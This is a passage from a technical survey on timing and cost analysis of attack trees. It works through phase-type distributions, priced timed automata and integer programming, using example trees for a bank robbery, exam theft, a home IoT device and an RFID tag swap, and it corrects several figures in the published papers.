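| Key only | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| Combination only | 0.320 | 0.200 |

The SEQ gate adds one phase for the break-in before these six and one for the escape after them, so the whole tree has 8 phases. The robbery takes 1 + 0.508 + 0.2 = 1.71 hours on average.

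The same construction works for any two chains, with m and n phases:

- SEQ joins the end of one chain to the start of the other and needs m + n phases.
- OR runs them side by side until one finishes and needs m × n phases.
- AND also runs them side by side, but has to continue with whichever is unfinished, and needs m × n + m + n phases.

Acyclic phase-type distributions are closed under sum, minimum and maximum, meaning that each operation produces another acyclic phase-type distribution. The analyst can therefore use the result of one gate directly as input to the next.

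Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga analyse the same tree with every step fixed at its mean duration. The robbery then takes 1.87 hours by cutting and 2.20 by unlocking, so they report a minimum time of 1.87 hours. With random durations, the mean time is lower than this minimum, because the robbers work on both routes at once and unlocking sometimes goes faster than usual. Unlocking opens the safe first in 33% of robberies, although on its own it takes nearly twice as long as cutting on average. About 66% of robberies have succeeded by 1.87 hours, so if durations really vary this much, a defender can't treat the fixed-duration minimum as a guaranteed delay.

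### A printed probability of 0.57

Arnold and colleagues ask how likely the robbers are to succeed within one hour. They first do this with the rules for untimed trees, which have no SEQ gate, so they treat SEQ as AND:

0.632 × (1 − (1 − 0.547) × (1 − 0.801)) × 0.993 = 0.57

The three factors are the separate probabilities that an hour is enough to break in, to open the safe and to escape. The paper reports that its timed method also gives 0.57.

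This can't be right. Suppose that the safe is already open, so that the robbers only have to break in and escape. The probability that they do both within t hours, one after the other, is

H(t) = 1 − (5e^(−t) − e^(−5t)) / 4

and H(1) is 0.542. Having to open a safe as well can't raise this to 0.57.

To get the correct value, subtract the robberies in which the break-in and the escape would fit into the hour but the safe takes too long. Let h be the density belonging to H, and let G(s) be the probability that the safe is still closed after s hours of work on it. G is the product of the probabilities that the unlocking and the cutting are both unfinished:

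G(s) = (e^(−s) + e^(−2s) − e^(−3s)) × e^(−3s)(1 + 3s)

F(1) = H(1) − ∫₀¹ h(1 − s) G(s) ds = 0.5418 − 0.2665 = 0.2753

So the robbers have a 27.5% chance of succeeding within an hour. The tool expression that Arnold and colleagues print for this tree uses the sum for SEQ, and they construct the sum correctly, so the mistake is probably in the reported number, not the method. It also doesn't affect their theorem about untimed trees, which covers only trees without SEQ gates.

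The same calculation for other deadlines shows what an analyst gets by treating sequential steps as parallel:

| Hours allowed | SEQ treated as AND | True SEQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.0% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.9% |

The AND gate always gives the higher probability of finishing by a deadline, since the longest of several durations is never more than their sum. The ratio between the two probabilities is largest for short deadlines, which are often the ones a defender cares about. If a guard returns every half hour, the risk with sequential steps is a quarter of what the AND gate gives.

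Overestimating the attacker's chance of success can lead the defender to spend money on the wrong thing. Suppose the bank installs barriers in the street that double the mean escape time to 0.4 hours. When the escape is modeled correctly, as starting after the break-in, the chance of a successful robbery within an hour falls from 27.5% to 20.3%, or by about a quarter. With an AND gate, it falls from 57.1% to 52.8%, or by about a thirteenth. The barriers seem to do almost nothing because the AND gate lets the escape run in parallel with the break-in, which usually takes much longer.

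### How chains grow, and how to shrink them

A computer can easily handle eight phases, but OR and AND gates multiply the sizes of their branches, and leaves with many phases make this worse. Pulungan and Hermanns show how fast the size grows with an example from reliability engineering, a fault tree with the same AND and OR gates as an attack tree. It models a computer with three processors, two memory modules and a bus, which fails when all the processors fail, both memory modules fail, or the bus fails. Pulungan and Hermanns keep each component's mean lifetime fixed and vary the number of phases that represent it.

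| Phases per component | Full chain | Largest chain during compression | Final chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 37,625 | 450 | 114 |
| 20 | 81,488,000 | 8,100 | 519 |
| 100 | over 10¹² | 208,500 | 2,679 |

In the first row, the 21 phases record which processors and which memory modules still work. The three processors are alike, and so are the two memory modules, so only the number of each still working matters. With one to three processors and one or two memory modules working, that leaves 3 × 2 = 6 phases, which give exactly the same distribution of time to failure as the original 21.

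Merging identical components is only the simplest kind of saving. The compression algorithm finds others in three steps:

1. It rearranges the chain into a single line, with the phases in increasing order of rate. Each phase leads only to the next, and all the branching of the original chain turns into a random choice of where to start. Every acyclic phase-type distribution has such a form, and 2n − 1 numbers are enough to describe one with n phases.
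2. It writes the Laplace transform of the distribution as a fraction. The denominator has one factor, (s + λ)/λ, for each phase, where λ is the rate of that phase. If the numerator is zero at s = −λ, it contains the same factor, which cancels, just as 6/9 reduces to 2/3. The distribution then doesn't need this phase.
3. It calculates new starting probabilities for the line without that phase. If none of them is negative, it deletes the phase. It then repeats the test with the rest.

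The running time grows with the cube of the number of phases, so compressing after every gate is faster than building the full chain first. In the largest example, the full chain would have had a trillion phases. With compression, the algorithm never had to handle more than 208,500, though it still took more than 60 hours.

Nothing cancels in the bank tree, so its eight phases are already the minimum. Its AND gate shows why some trees are hard to compress. The probability that the robbers can't yet unlock the safe contains three different exponentials, e^(−t), e^(−2t) and e^(−3t), and each needs its own phase. If k parallel steps all have different rates, there are normally 2^k − 1 exponentials, which is over a million for 20 steps.

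Pulungan and Hermanns proved a similar result for Erlang distributions in 2008. According to the abstract on APHzip's *Publications* page, even the smallest chain for the maximum of several Erlang distributions grows exponentially with their number. In the computer example, the final chain has exactly 27n − 21 phases when each component has n. Compression therefore makes it practical to represent each step precisely, but many different steps under one AND gate can still make the chain too large.

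### Where the leaf distributions come from

APHzip, the web tool that implements this method, takes an expression such as con(exp(1), exp(5)) for a break-in followed by an escape, and returns a compressed chain. The analyst must supply the distributions of the leaves, and Arnold and colleagues suggest two ways to choose them. If there are records of how long a step took in the past, a program called G-Fit fits a mixture of Erlang distributions to them. Otherwise, the analyst uses an exponential distribution with an expert's estimate of the mean.

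The shape of the distribution makes some difference. If the expert had given only the mean time for cutting the safe open, 0.67 hours, the analyst would have used exp(1.5) in place of erl(2, 3), and the probability of success within an hour would have been 30.9% instead of 27.5%.

An error in the means changes the result much more. If every step takes twice as long as the expert estimates, which is equivalent to halving the time allowed, the true probability is 5.2%. If every step takes half as long, it is 70.1%. An error of a factor of two in either direction doesn't seem unusual for an expert estimating how long an attacker needs to get a combination out of a bank employee.

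Arnold and colleagues accept that realistic timing data are hard to get and that attackers are unpredictable, but they defend the method as a way to ask "what if" questions and compare designs. An error that slows down or speeds up every step equally matters less for comparisons, though it can still reverse the ranking of two options if the comparison depends on a deadline.

### A student, an exam and two countermeasures

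One such comparison concerns a student who wants to steal an upcoming exam. The student can bribe or threaten the lecturer, get into the office for a printed copy, or hack the file repository or the mail server. The tree has 12 leaves and 9 gates. Arnold and colleagues estimated an exponential or Erlang distribution for each leaf, with time measured in hours.

The school is considering two countermeasures. Under A, it buys deposit boxes with passwords, which makes stealing a key useless. Under B, it forbids staff to email exams, which removes every attack through the mailbox. The school is open for 12 hours, so it wants to know which measure reduces the chance of a theft within that time more.

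| | Phases before compression | Phases after | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 15,121 | 160 | 9.4 |
| A: deposit boxes | 3,025 | 76 | 1.3 |
| B: no exams by email | 5,041 | 157 | 5.3 |

Countermeasure B is better. It reduces the probability of a theft within 12 hours by a third, and a rule costs less than a set of deposit boxes. This result depends on the deadline, since every curve in this model eventually rises to 1.

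The comparison also assumes that each measure works perfectly. Arnold and colleagues model a countermeasure by deleting the leaves or branches it blocks. Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw, in *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*, object to this because many defences take effect only after a delay, or only in part. For example, a single lecturer can break a rule against emailing exams. If one in five exams still goes out by email, the mailbox branch should stay in the tree for those exams, and B loses a fifth of its benefit on average. The ranking might stay the same, but we can't tell from the published curves.

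A tree's size is a poor predictor of how much computation it requires. The exam tree needs 15,121 phases, while a tree for the Stuxnet worm in the same paper has two more leaves but needs only 94. Arnold and colleagues attribute the long computing times mostly to leaves with many phases.

### Ten billion states in nine pieces

Their largest case, from the European research project TREsPASS, is a payment system that would let elderly and disabled people order and pay for groceries through a box attached to their television. The attacker is a carer who wants to use the box to steal from the person they care for, for example by taking the payment card and talking the victim into revealing the password. The tree has 92 leaves and 56 gates and is up to 14 levels deep.

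The full chain would have about 10¹⁰ states, and Arnold and colleagues estimate that compressing and analysing it would take several weeks. They instead cut the tree at its OR gates into nine subtrees. For each subtree they computed the probability of success by each time in a list, then combined the nine results with the ordinary OR rule.

The nine chains have 647 states in total, or 482 after compression, and the whole calculation took 552 seconds. The calculation loses no accuracy, because the OR rule is exact for independent subtrees.

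With the shortcut, much of the growth in states seems avoidable, because in a tree without shared steps only the SEQ gates need more than the untimed rules. Even for those gates, a computer can evaluate the integral numerically without building a chain. The chain is most useful when the analyst wants to pass the result to a model checker or another model that works with phases.

For confidentiality reasons, Arnold and colleagues show only the final curve of the payment case, not the tree, so nobody outside the project can check the inputs. Companies rarely publish real attack trees, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga tested their algorithm on 2,400 artificial ones.

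### Steps that count twice

The nine subtrees could not share any steps. The whole method has this restriction because its rules for all three gates assume that the branches are independent. If a step appears in two branches, the method treats it as two separate steps, each with its own random duration.

The error can go in either direction. Suppose a thief can reach a file by two routes. Both need the same stolen password, and each also needs one step of its own. The time each of the three steps takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. The gate rules give a 64% chance of success within an hour, but the correct figure is 55%. The rules overestimate the chance because they in effect treat the password theft as two independent attempts, one for each route.

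In another example, modelled on the office that Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describe, one forged badge opens two barriers, and each barrier can also be opened by a trick of its own. With the same durations, the rules give 75% instead of the correct 78% because they don't account for the badge opening both barriers at the same moment.

Whether an analyst can copy a shared step depends on what the step represents. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga distinguish two readings of a leaf with several parents. Under multiple activation, the attacker must repeat the step for each parent, as when opening a door that locks itself after every use. The analyst can then copy the leaf and continue as usual. Under single activation, the attacker performs the step once and the result counts for every parent, as when stealing a password. To get the right distribution, the analyst must then keep the shared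 step and everything that depends on it in one chain.

Only the parts of the tree that contain shared steps need this. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga call a part a module if it connects to the rest of the tree only through its top node, and they analyse modules separately. Shared steps seem to be normal in practice, because an attacker can often use one password or one infected laptop in several parts of an attack. Kumar (2018) calls the assumption that nodes are never shared "strong and unrealistic" in *Truth or Dare*, a doctoral thesis on attack trees.

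### Later models: order, commitment and response

Researchers disagree about what an AND gate means. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) quotes a claim that the children of an AND gate always happen in sequence, and notes that most of the literature contradicts it. An analyst who assumes a fixed sequence makes the opposite mistake to the one in the bank tree, and overestimates the time robbers need when they can look for the key while an accomplice talks to the employee. The paper recommends a separate gate for sequential steps, so that whoever draws the tree has to decide whether the steps must happen in order.

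*Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) adds a defender. It uses ATCalc, an extension of the fault-tree tool DFTCalc. According to the University of Twente's *What is DFTCalc?*, DFTCalc calculates a system's reliability over a given period and its mean time to failure. In ATCalc, each leaf waits for a signal from its parent, runs for an exponentially distributed time and then signals success to its parent. A countermeasure has two such steps, in which the defender first detects the attack and then stops it.

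Their example is an attack by a malicious insider over ten hours. They start from a probability of success p for each leaf and convert it into a rate:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

For instance, a 25% chance of success within ten hours gives a rate of 0.029 per hour and a mean of about 35 hours. The formula makes sense only if p is the probability of success within the time t. Kumar and colleagues instead describe p as the eventual probability of success, which is always 1 for an exponential duration, as they point out themselves. It is also unclear how they chose t, since the text describes ten hours but the axis of their plot is in seconds. Their finding that detection and mitigation delay the attacker is plausible, but the length of the delay means little while the unit is uncertain.

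The OR gate can also be read in several ways. Kumar's thesis adds a sequential OR, where the attacker tries one alternative and moves on to the next only if the first fails. This suits a burglar working alone much better than the usual rule, but it requires leaves that can fail, and plain exponential leaves never fail.

Jhawar and colleagues use yet another kind of OR gate. In their chain, all the alternatives start at the same time, but once the attacker makes progress on one, the others stay at their starting point. Robbers who find the key first therefore wait for the combination and never go back to the cutting torch. This resembles the forgetful attacker in the Unix study, who drops an old route after entering a new one.

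This rule keeps the chain small because the sizes of the alternatives add up instead of multiplying, so opening the safe takes four phases instead of six. In the bank tree, with the cutting modelled as two exponential steps in sequence, the rule also raises the mean robbery time from 1.71 to 1.95 hours and lowers the chance of success within an hour from 27.5% to 22.8%. Both versions start from the same drawing and the same five leaf distributions, so an analyst who reports such a number should also state which kind of robber the OR gate represents.

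The phases record progress and time but not money, and Arnold and colleagues leave the costs of attack steps to future work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) complain in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* that existing methods tend to serve only specific measures, and this method is a clear example. A bank can't use it to find out whether the robbers who finish within the hour are also the ones who could afford the cutting torch.

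## A home device compromise: the cheapest attack within a deadline

To find out whether a fast attack is also an affordable one, an analyst has to track money and time in the same model. A priced timed automaton does this by putting a price on each unit of time spent waiting in a location and on each move. Krichen and Alroobaea, in *A New Model-based Framework for Testing Security of IoT Systems*, add up the cost of a run as

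cost = Σᵢ (rᵢ × dᵢ + pᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the time the attacker waits in the i-th location, rᵢ is the price per unit of time there, and pᵢ is the price of the move that follows.

In the burglary automaton from the first section, the burglar spends one to three days outside and then two to six days inside. We assume that a day outside costs $100, breaking in costs $500, and a day inside costs $300 because the burglar has to pay someone to keep quiet. In the cheapest run, the burglar moves as early as possible and spends $100 + $500 + $600 = $1,200.

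Now suppose the burglar can't finish before day five, when a buyer comes to collect the goods. The burglar has two more days to fill, and spending them outside is cheaper. Three days outside and two inside cost $1,400, while one day outside and four inside cost $1,800. So the cheapest run is not always the one that makes each move as early as possible.

### Zones and cost-guided search

The burglar can move at infinitely many different moments, which a model checker groups into zones. A zone is a set of clock values that a few inequalities describe. Let x be the number of days since the break-in and y the number of days since the start. All the ways to finish on or after day five then form a single zone:

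2 ≤ x ≤ 6, 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 3, y ≥ 5

On a graph of x and y, this zone is a four-sided figure. The cost at each point is 100(y − x) + 500 + 300x. Because this formula is linear, its lowest value in the zone is at a corner. The costs at the four corners are $1,400, $1,800, $2,400 and $2,600, so the minimum is $1,400. A tool that stores each zone with its cost formula can therefore find the exact minimum over infinitely many runs with a little arithmetic.

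UPPAAL CORA is a branch of the model checker UPPAAL for this kind of problem. The analyst puts prices on delays and actions, and the tool finds the cheapest path to a given goal, according to *UPPAAL CORA*, CPS-VO's entry in a directory of research tools.

A cost-guided search always picks the cheapest run to extend next. Since no step has a negative price, the first run it picks that has reached the goal is the cheapest way to get there. The search can also drop a run if another has reached the same location and clock values for less money.

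### One automaton for each node

Arcile and André date the first translation of attack trees into timed automata to 2015, when Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga gave every leaf and every gate its own priced timed automaton. These automata coordinate through signals. A starting automaton activates the root, and each gate then activates its children. An AND gate activates them all at once, while a SEQ gate activates the next child only when the previous one has succeeded. An active leaf starts its clock, runs for its duration, adds its price to the total and signals success to its parent. The attack succeeds when the root's automaton succeeds.

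Krichen and Alroobaea reuse this translation and describe the leaf in more detail. The leaf has one condition for starting and another for succeeding, and both can depend on the resources the attacker has left. For example, a bribe of $5,000 could start only if the attacker still has $5,000. If the condition for succeeding is false when the time is up, the leaf ends in a failed location.

An OR gate succeeds as soon as one child does, but if its automaton starts every child, the attacker pays for all of them. To find the cheapest attack, the model must let the attacker start only one child.

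The model checker combines all these automata into one and searches it for the cheapest run that reaches the root. Wideł and colleagues add that the method can rank attacks, for example by listing the ten cheapest. A defender can use the ranking to see how much blocking the cheapest attack would raise the minimum cost.

One of the 2015 examples is a tree for stealing a company's software code by bribery, a network attack or a physical robbery. Each branch is a SEQ gate. In the bribery branch, for example, the attacker first bribes a programmer, who then obtains the code.

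*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, a 2006 paper by Buldas and colleagues, has a very similar tree. In both, the attacker has to turn the stolen code into a product before the victim releases theirs. This gives the theft a deadline, and even a cheap theft is useless if it misses it. The 2006 tree also has a leaf for the system having a bug, which can't have a duration, like the weak-encryption leaf in the first section.

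With prices and durations on the leaves of the software-theft tree, an analysis can find the route that uses the least of one resource, rank the routes, or plot the best trade-offs between several resources. Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga found that their method's results agreed with existing analyses of trees from the literature. This is good evidence that the translation into priced timed automata is correct, but it is not good evidence that the prices are accurate.

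### Seven steps to a home device

*Effective Analysis of Attack Trees* (Kumar, Schivo and colleagues, 2018) presents ATTop, a program that converts attack trees between the file formats of several tools and translates them into timed automata for UPPAAL. In these automata, each leaf has only three locations: waiting for activation, active and completed. A leaf with a duration of five hours cannot complete before its clock reaches 5 or stay active past 5, so it takes exactly five hours.

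The example is an attack on an internet-connected home device. The attacker must get into the home network, exploit a flaw in the device's software and run a malicious script, in that order. Getting into the network requires both credentials and a wired or wireless connection.

| Step | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Get credentials | $100 | 10 |
| Cable: find a port | $10 | 1 |
| Cable: imitate a permitted device's hardware address | $50 | 0.5 |
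| Wireless: find the network | $10 | 5 |
| Wireless: break its encryption keys | $100 | 2 |
| Exploit the flaw | $10 | 1 |
| Run the script | $100 | 0.5 |

The three steps that every attack needs cost $210. The cable adds $60 and the wireless connection adds $110, so the two attacks cost $270 and $320. Both take 11.5 hours, because the attacker can set up either connection during the 10 hours it takes to get the credentials.

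Kumar and colleagues used three tools to answer three questions about this tree. ATCalc, the tool from the previous section, computed the probability of success over time, but it can't compute costs. ADTool computed the minimum cost, $270. Wolters (2016), in *Analysis of Attack Trees with Timed Automata*, criticizes ADTool for handling only one attribute at a time. UPPAAL searched for the fastest attack, and ATTop turned several pages of UPPAAL's output into a simple chart of five steps with start and end times. The UPPAAL analysis took 6.5 seconds, including the translations.

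The chart shows the wireless attack. The same attack is labeled the cheapest in the caption of the tree diagram, but by the printed prices it costs $50 more than the attack by cable. The mistake is in the caption. UPPAAL was searching for the fastest attack, and it correctly returned one of the two that tie at 11.5 hours.

A search that minimises one measure places no limit on the others. If breaking the wireless keys cost $10,000, the same chart would still correctly show a fastest attack. A defender who read it as a prediction might then pay for better wireless encryption, which would change neither the minimum cost nor the minimum time.

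A second search solves the problem by finding the cheapest attack that takes at most 11.5 hours. Kumar lists the cheapest attack within the minimum time as a separate output for this kind of analysis. ATTop's queries can also include such limits. One example query in the 2018 paper checks whether an attack can succeed within 10 days for no more than $900.

Oddly, the chart also shows the attacker breaking the wireless keys in the first two hours but not finding the network until hour five. The model allows this because the steps run in parallel. A SEQ gate would have been more realistic, but it wouldn't change the total time, because finding the network and then breaking its keys would take seven hours, while getting the credentials takes ten.

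The time needed to get the credentials determines the minimum attack time, as long as the connection is ready within ten hours. A locked cupboard that adds four hours to finding a cable port would leave that minimum at 11.5 hours, but each extra hour needed to get the credentials would add an hour to it.

### Paying for speed

The published tree gives the attacker no way to trade money for time. Suppose that the attacker can also buy the credentials for $1,000, which takes one hour. There are then four attacks:

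| Connection | Credentials | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Collected | 11.5 | $270 |
| Wireless | Collected | 11.5 | $320 |
| Cable | Bought | 2.5 | $1,170 |
| Wireless | Bought | 6.5 | $1,220 |

The Pareto front is the set of attacks for which no other attack is better on one measure without being worse on another. Here, those are the two cable attacks, (11.5 hours, $270) and (2.5 hours, $1,170). The wireless attacks are not on the front because, for each one, a cable attack is cheaper and at least as fast.

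If the attack must finish before the owner returns from work eight hours later, the cheapest attack costs $1,170 instead of $270. The minimum cost is the same for any deadline from 2.5 hours up to just under 11.5. In this model, shortening an absence from twelve hours to eleven therefore more than quadruples the attacker's minimum cost, but shortening it further to three hours doesn't raise that cost.

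The front also changes the value of a defence, because it counts time as well as cost. Locking away the cable ports raises the minimum cost of an attack only from $270 to $320, but it raises the shortest attack time from 2.5 hours to 6.5. If the owner is away for six hours at most, the locked ports stop every attack in the tree. Either measure alone still leaves an attack possible, for $1,170 with only the six-hour limit and for $320 with only the lock.

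With the wireless steps in a realistic order, the shortest wireless attack takes 8.5 hours instead of 6.5, so locked ports would also be enough to protect the home during an eight-hour absence. Choosing between AND and SEQ made no difference when getting the credentials took ten hours, but it does once the attacker can buy them.

Wideł and colleagues note that UPPAAL CORA can optimize one measure when the analyst fixes all the others, so repeated searches can trace the front. With no deadline, the search reaches the root at $270 without exploring the $1,000 credentials, because it explores cheaper runs first. A deadline just under 11.5 hours rules out every run that collects the credentials, and the cheapest remaining run costs $1,170. No run reaches the root in under 2.5 hours, so the front is complete. Because waiting is free here, the cheapest run may contain idle time, and the analyst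 must also search for the shortest run at each price.

A tree this simple doesn't need a model checker. *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees*, by Aslanyan and Nielson, describes a bottom-up method for cost and probability that passes on only the efficient values at each node. The same idea works for time and cost:

1. The cable takes 1 hour and costs $60, and the wireless connection takes 5 hours and costs $110. The OR gate keeps only (1 h, $60).
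2. For the credentials, both (10 h, $100) and (1 h, $1,000) are efficient, so both stay.
3. The AND gate takes the longer time and adds the costs, which gives (10 h, $160) and (1 h, $1,060).
4. The last two steps add 1.5 hours and $110, which gives (11.5 h, $270) and (2.5 h, $1,170).

The wireless connection disappears in the first step, so this method could not have returned the $320 attack.

Discarding the inefficient pairs early is safe only if the branches share no steps. The lists can also grow long. Wideł and colleagues point out that with enough different costs per step, the number of efficient attacks can be exponential in the size of the tree. *Cost damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) proves that finding the most damage an attacker can do within a budget is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. But a faster bottom-up calculation works if the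 diagram is a true tree.

### How many people carry out the attack

The 11.5-hour figure is for an attacker who can work on the connection and the credentials at the same time. A single operator who does one step at a time needs 13 hours for the $270 attack, the sum of its five durations, and 18.5 hours for the wireless attack, so the two attacks no longer tie.

| Operators | Cable, credentials collected ($270) | Cable, credentials bought ($1,170) |
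|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 11.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 | 11.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

The fastest attack needs three people because 2.5 hours of work must be done in the first hour. One person buys the credentials, another finds the port and a third imitates the hardware address. With the slower way of getting the credentials, two people are enough.

Suppose the deadline is 12 hours. Two operators can carry out the $270 attack in time, but an operator working alone has to buy the credentials, which raises the cost to $1,170. A second operator is therefore worth up to $900 to the attacker. An analyst who leaves out the number of operators will usually get the figure for an unlimited team, because an AND gate starts all its children at once. One way to impose a limit in UPPAAL is a shared counter of free operators. Each leaf subtracts one from the counter when it starts and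 adds one back when it finishes.

Whether one person needs 13 hours depends on how they spend the ten hours it takes to get the credentials. If the attacker sends a deceptive email and waits for a reply, they can set up the cable in the meantime, and the attack takes 11.5 hours. If they spend those ten hours on the phone, it takes 13. A leaf with only a cost and a duration doesn't show whether the attacker is busy or waiting during that time.

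Wages are another reason to put a price on time. If the single operator earns $50 an hour, the slow attack costs $270 + $650 = $920 and the fast one costs $1,170 + $200 = $1,370. At $100 an hour, both cost $1,570. Above that wage, the fast attack, which buys the credentials, is cheaper even without a deadline. A defender who looks only at the prices of the steps would miss that an attacker who pays skilled staff may choose the fast attack to save money.

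*Hackers vs. Security* (Arias, Budde and colleagues, 2019) models attack-defence trees as multi-agent systems to study how the set of agents affects attack time. Arcile and André describe the resulting tool, adt2amas, which generates the multi-agent model from a tree and can export it as timed automata.

With two operators, the bottom-up method no longer works in general, because the time for one branch depends on whether the other branch needs the same operator. An analyst therefore has to schedule the attack as a whole. With one operator the calculation is easy, because the total time is the sum of the step durations.

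### Exact results from uncertain inputs

UPPAAL CORA's results are exact for the model, but small errors in the inputs can change them a lot. With two operators and a 12-hour deadline, the cheapest attack costs $270. If collecting the credentials takes 11 hours instead of 10, that attack misses the deadline and the minimum cost rises to $1,170, more than four times as much.

Wolters's templates allow a leaf to have a minimum and a maximum duration instead of a fixed one. But a search for the fastest or cheapest attack uses whichever delay is best for the attacker. If getting the credentials takes 8 to 12 hours, the minimum attack time is 9.5 hours, even though the attacker can't choose how long that step takes. Random delays avoid this problem, but they usually require simulation instead of exact search.

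The search also assumes a fully informed attacker. One who knows less might set up the wireless connection first, find that it doesn't give access to the device, and then switch to the cable. This attacker spends $380, including $110 wasted on the wireless steps. The computed minimum is therefore a lower limit on what real attackers spend, if the prices are right and the tree contains every route.

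The size of the tree also limits the analysis. Kumar and colleagues warn that computing exact results with UPPAAL CORA leads to state explosion, which restricts it to smaller problems. If each leaf is waiting, active or completed, seven leaves have up to 2,187 combinations and twenty have up to 3.5 billion. The gates rule out many of these combinations, but the clocks multiply the number of states for those that remain.

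Part of the growth is unnecessary because when two independent steps finish at about the same moment, the model checker may explore both orders, even though the order doesn't affect the attack. Arcile and André describe a later method by Petrucci and colleagues that uses the layers of the tree to skip some of these repetitions.

### Minimum time without automata

When only the minimum attack time matters, there are much faster methods. The bottom-up rules from the first section take time proportional to the size of the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga show that the result is exact if no node has more than one parent or if the tree has no SEQ gates.

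In the second case, counting a shared step twice doesn't change the time, because an AND gate takes the maximum of its inputs. If a ten-hour step is counted twice, the result is max(10, 10) = 10. Counting a step twice can give the wrong cost, however, as the forged badge in the first section shows. So in a tree with shared steps but no required order, the minimum time is easy to compute, but the minimum cost can be hard.

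For the remaining trees, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga turn the problem into an integer program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every node v gets a finishing time f(v), and the solver minimizes the root's finishing time. A leaf can't finish before its duration has passed, and an AND gate can't finish until all its children have finished.

An OR gate is harder to express, because it has to wait for only one child. In the device tree, the program adds two switches, x₁ for the cable and x₂ for the wireless connection. Each is 0 or 1, and at least one must be 1. It also needs a number larger than any possible attack time. The seven durations add up to 20 hours, so 21 is enough:

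f(access) ≥ f(cable) + 21(x₁ − 1)

f(access) ≥ f(wireless) + 21(x₂ − 1)

If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first line requires access to wait for the cable. The second requires only that f(access) is at least 5 − 21 = −16, which is always true, so the solver can ignore the wireless connection. But in the published tree the attack takes 11.5 hours whichever switch is set to 1, so this method may also return the more expensive attack.

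For a SEQ gate, the program compares every leaf under one child with every leaf under the next, and marks the gate unreachable if a later step starts before an earlier one has finished. Each comparison is an inequality, so the number of inequalities grows roughly with the square of the number of leaves.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga built their 2,400 test trees of 8 to 262 nodes by joining nine published ones. Half had relatively many modules (self-contained parts), and half had fewer. They compared the integer program with enumeration, which lists candidate attacks and picks the fastest. They also ran both methods module by module, and stopped any calculation that reached 10,000 seconds.

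| Method | Median, more modules | Longest, more modules | Median, fewer modules | Longest, fewer modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 1.4 s | 19 s | 1.3 s | 5 s |
| Integer program by module | 3.1 s | 30 s | 2.8 s | 9 s |
| Enumeration by module | 2.8 s | stopped at 10,000 s | 3.2 s | stopped at 10,000 s |

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga tried enumeration without modules only on trees of up to 160 nodes because it did so badly. Among those with more than 140 nodes, it failed to finish on 21% of the trees with more modules and 14% of the others. More surprisingly, splitting the tree into modules made the integer program slower. The researchers suspect that the commercial solver already does something equivalent.

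These times are encouraging for large trees. The grocery-payment tree from the previous section has 148 nodes, well within the tested range. But the artificial trees have mostly random durations, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the trees that companies keep secret. For published trees of up to 25 nodes, every method took less than a second, so the choice of method hardly matters for a tree as small as the home device's. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues offer more general algorithms that use binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store which combinations of steps succeed, and can therefore compute measures other than time.

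The experiments don't include priced timed automata, because the two approaches define the minimum time differently. According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, the automata give only a lower limit, since the fastest run may correspond to an attack that nobody can carry out. Suppose a burglar must switch off an alarm before opening a vault, but the switch is inside the vault. A tree could express this as an AND gate over two SEQ gates, one with the alarm first and one with the vault first. If the alarm takes two hours and the vault three, a translation that copies shared steps gives a five-hour attack, while the integer program has no solution because no attack is possible.

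## A swapped shop tag: simulating attackers who choose, fail and retry

A search like UPPAAL CORA's picks the most favourable delay at every step. If steps can take anywhere from 0 to 20 time units and cost money only while they last, the result is useless, because the cheapest attack takes no time and is free. A realistic figure requires random delays, steps that can fail, and a rule for how the attacker decides what to try next.

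Jensen and colleagues do this for a thief who wants to swap an RFID tag in a shop. An RFID tag is a chip that a scanner reads by radio, and swapping it could make an expensive article scan as a cheap one. They extend a 2016 model by Gadyatskaya and colleagues. The scenario comes from a warehouse case study in *Attribute Decoration of Attack–Defense Trees*.

### The tree as a true-or-false condition

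An attack-defence tree includes the defender's measures as well as the attacker's actions. The thief can bribe an employee after identifying a suitable one, threaten or blackmail someone, send the shop false tags, or infiltrate the management and order replacement tags. The shop has four possible defences: security training, a threat to fire dishonest staff, training against tricks, and tag authentication. The whole tree is a single logical formula, in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

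(identify ∧ bribe ∧ ¬(security training ∧ threat to fire)) ∨ threaten ∨ blackmail ∨ (¬trick training ∧ (false tags ∨ (infiltrate ∧ order ∧ ¬(authentication ∧ ¬break authentication))))

An action's variable is false until the action succeeds, and true from then on. A defence's variable is true if the shop has that defence. The attack succeeds when the formula becomes true.

The formula already shows that the shop can't rule out an attack, since none of its defences blocks threats or blackmail. Bribery fails only if the shop both provides security training and threatens to fire employees. Authentication blocks only the infiltration route, and only until the thief breaks it.

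Mediouni, Nouri and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Security Risks through Attack Strategies Exploration*, use the same tree with fixed costs per attempt and let every action take between 0 and 20 time units. Jensen and colleagues don't report the durations they use.

| Action | Chance of success | Cost per unit of time (Jensen and colleagues) | Cost per attempt (Mediouni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
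| Identify an employee | 0.8 | 4 | 80 |
| Bribe the employee | 0.7 | 5 | 100 |
| Threaten | 0.7 | 5 | 700 |
| Blackmail | 0.7 | 5 | 700 |
| Send false tags | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
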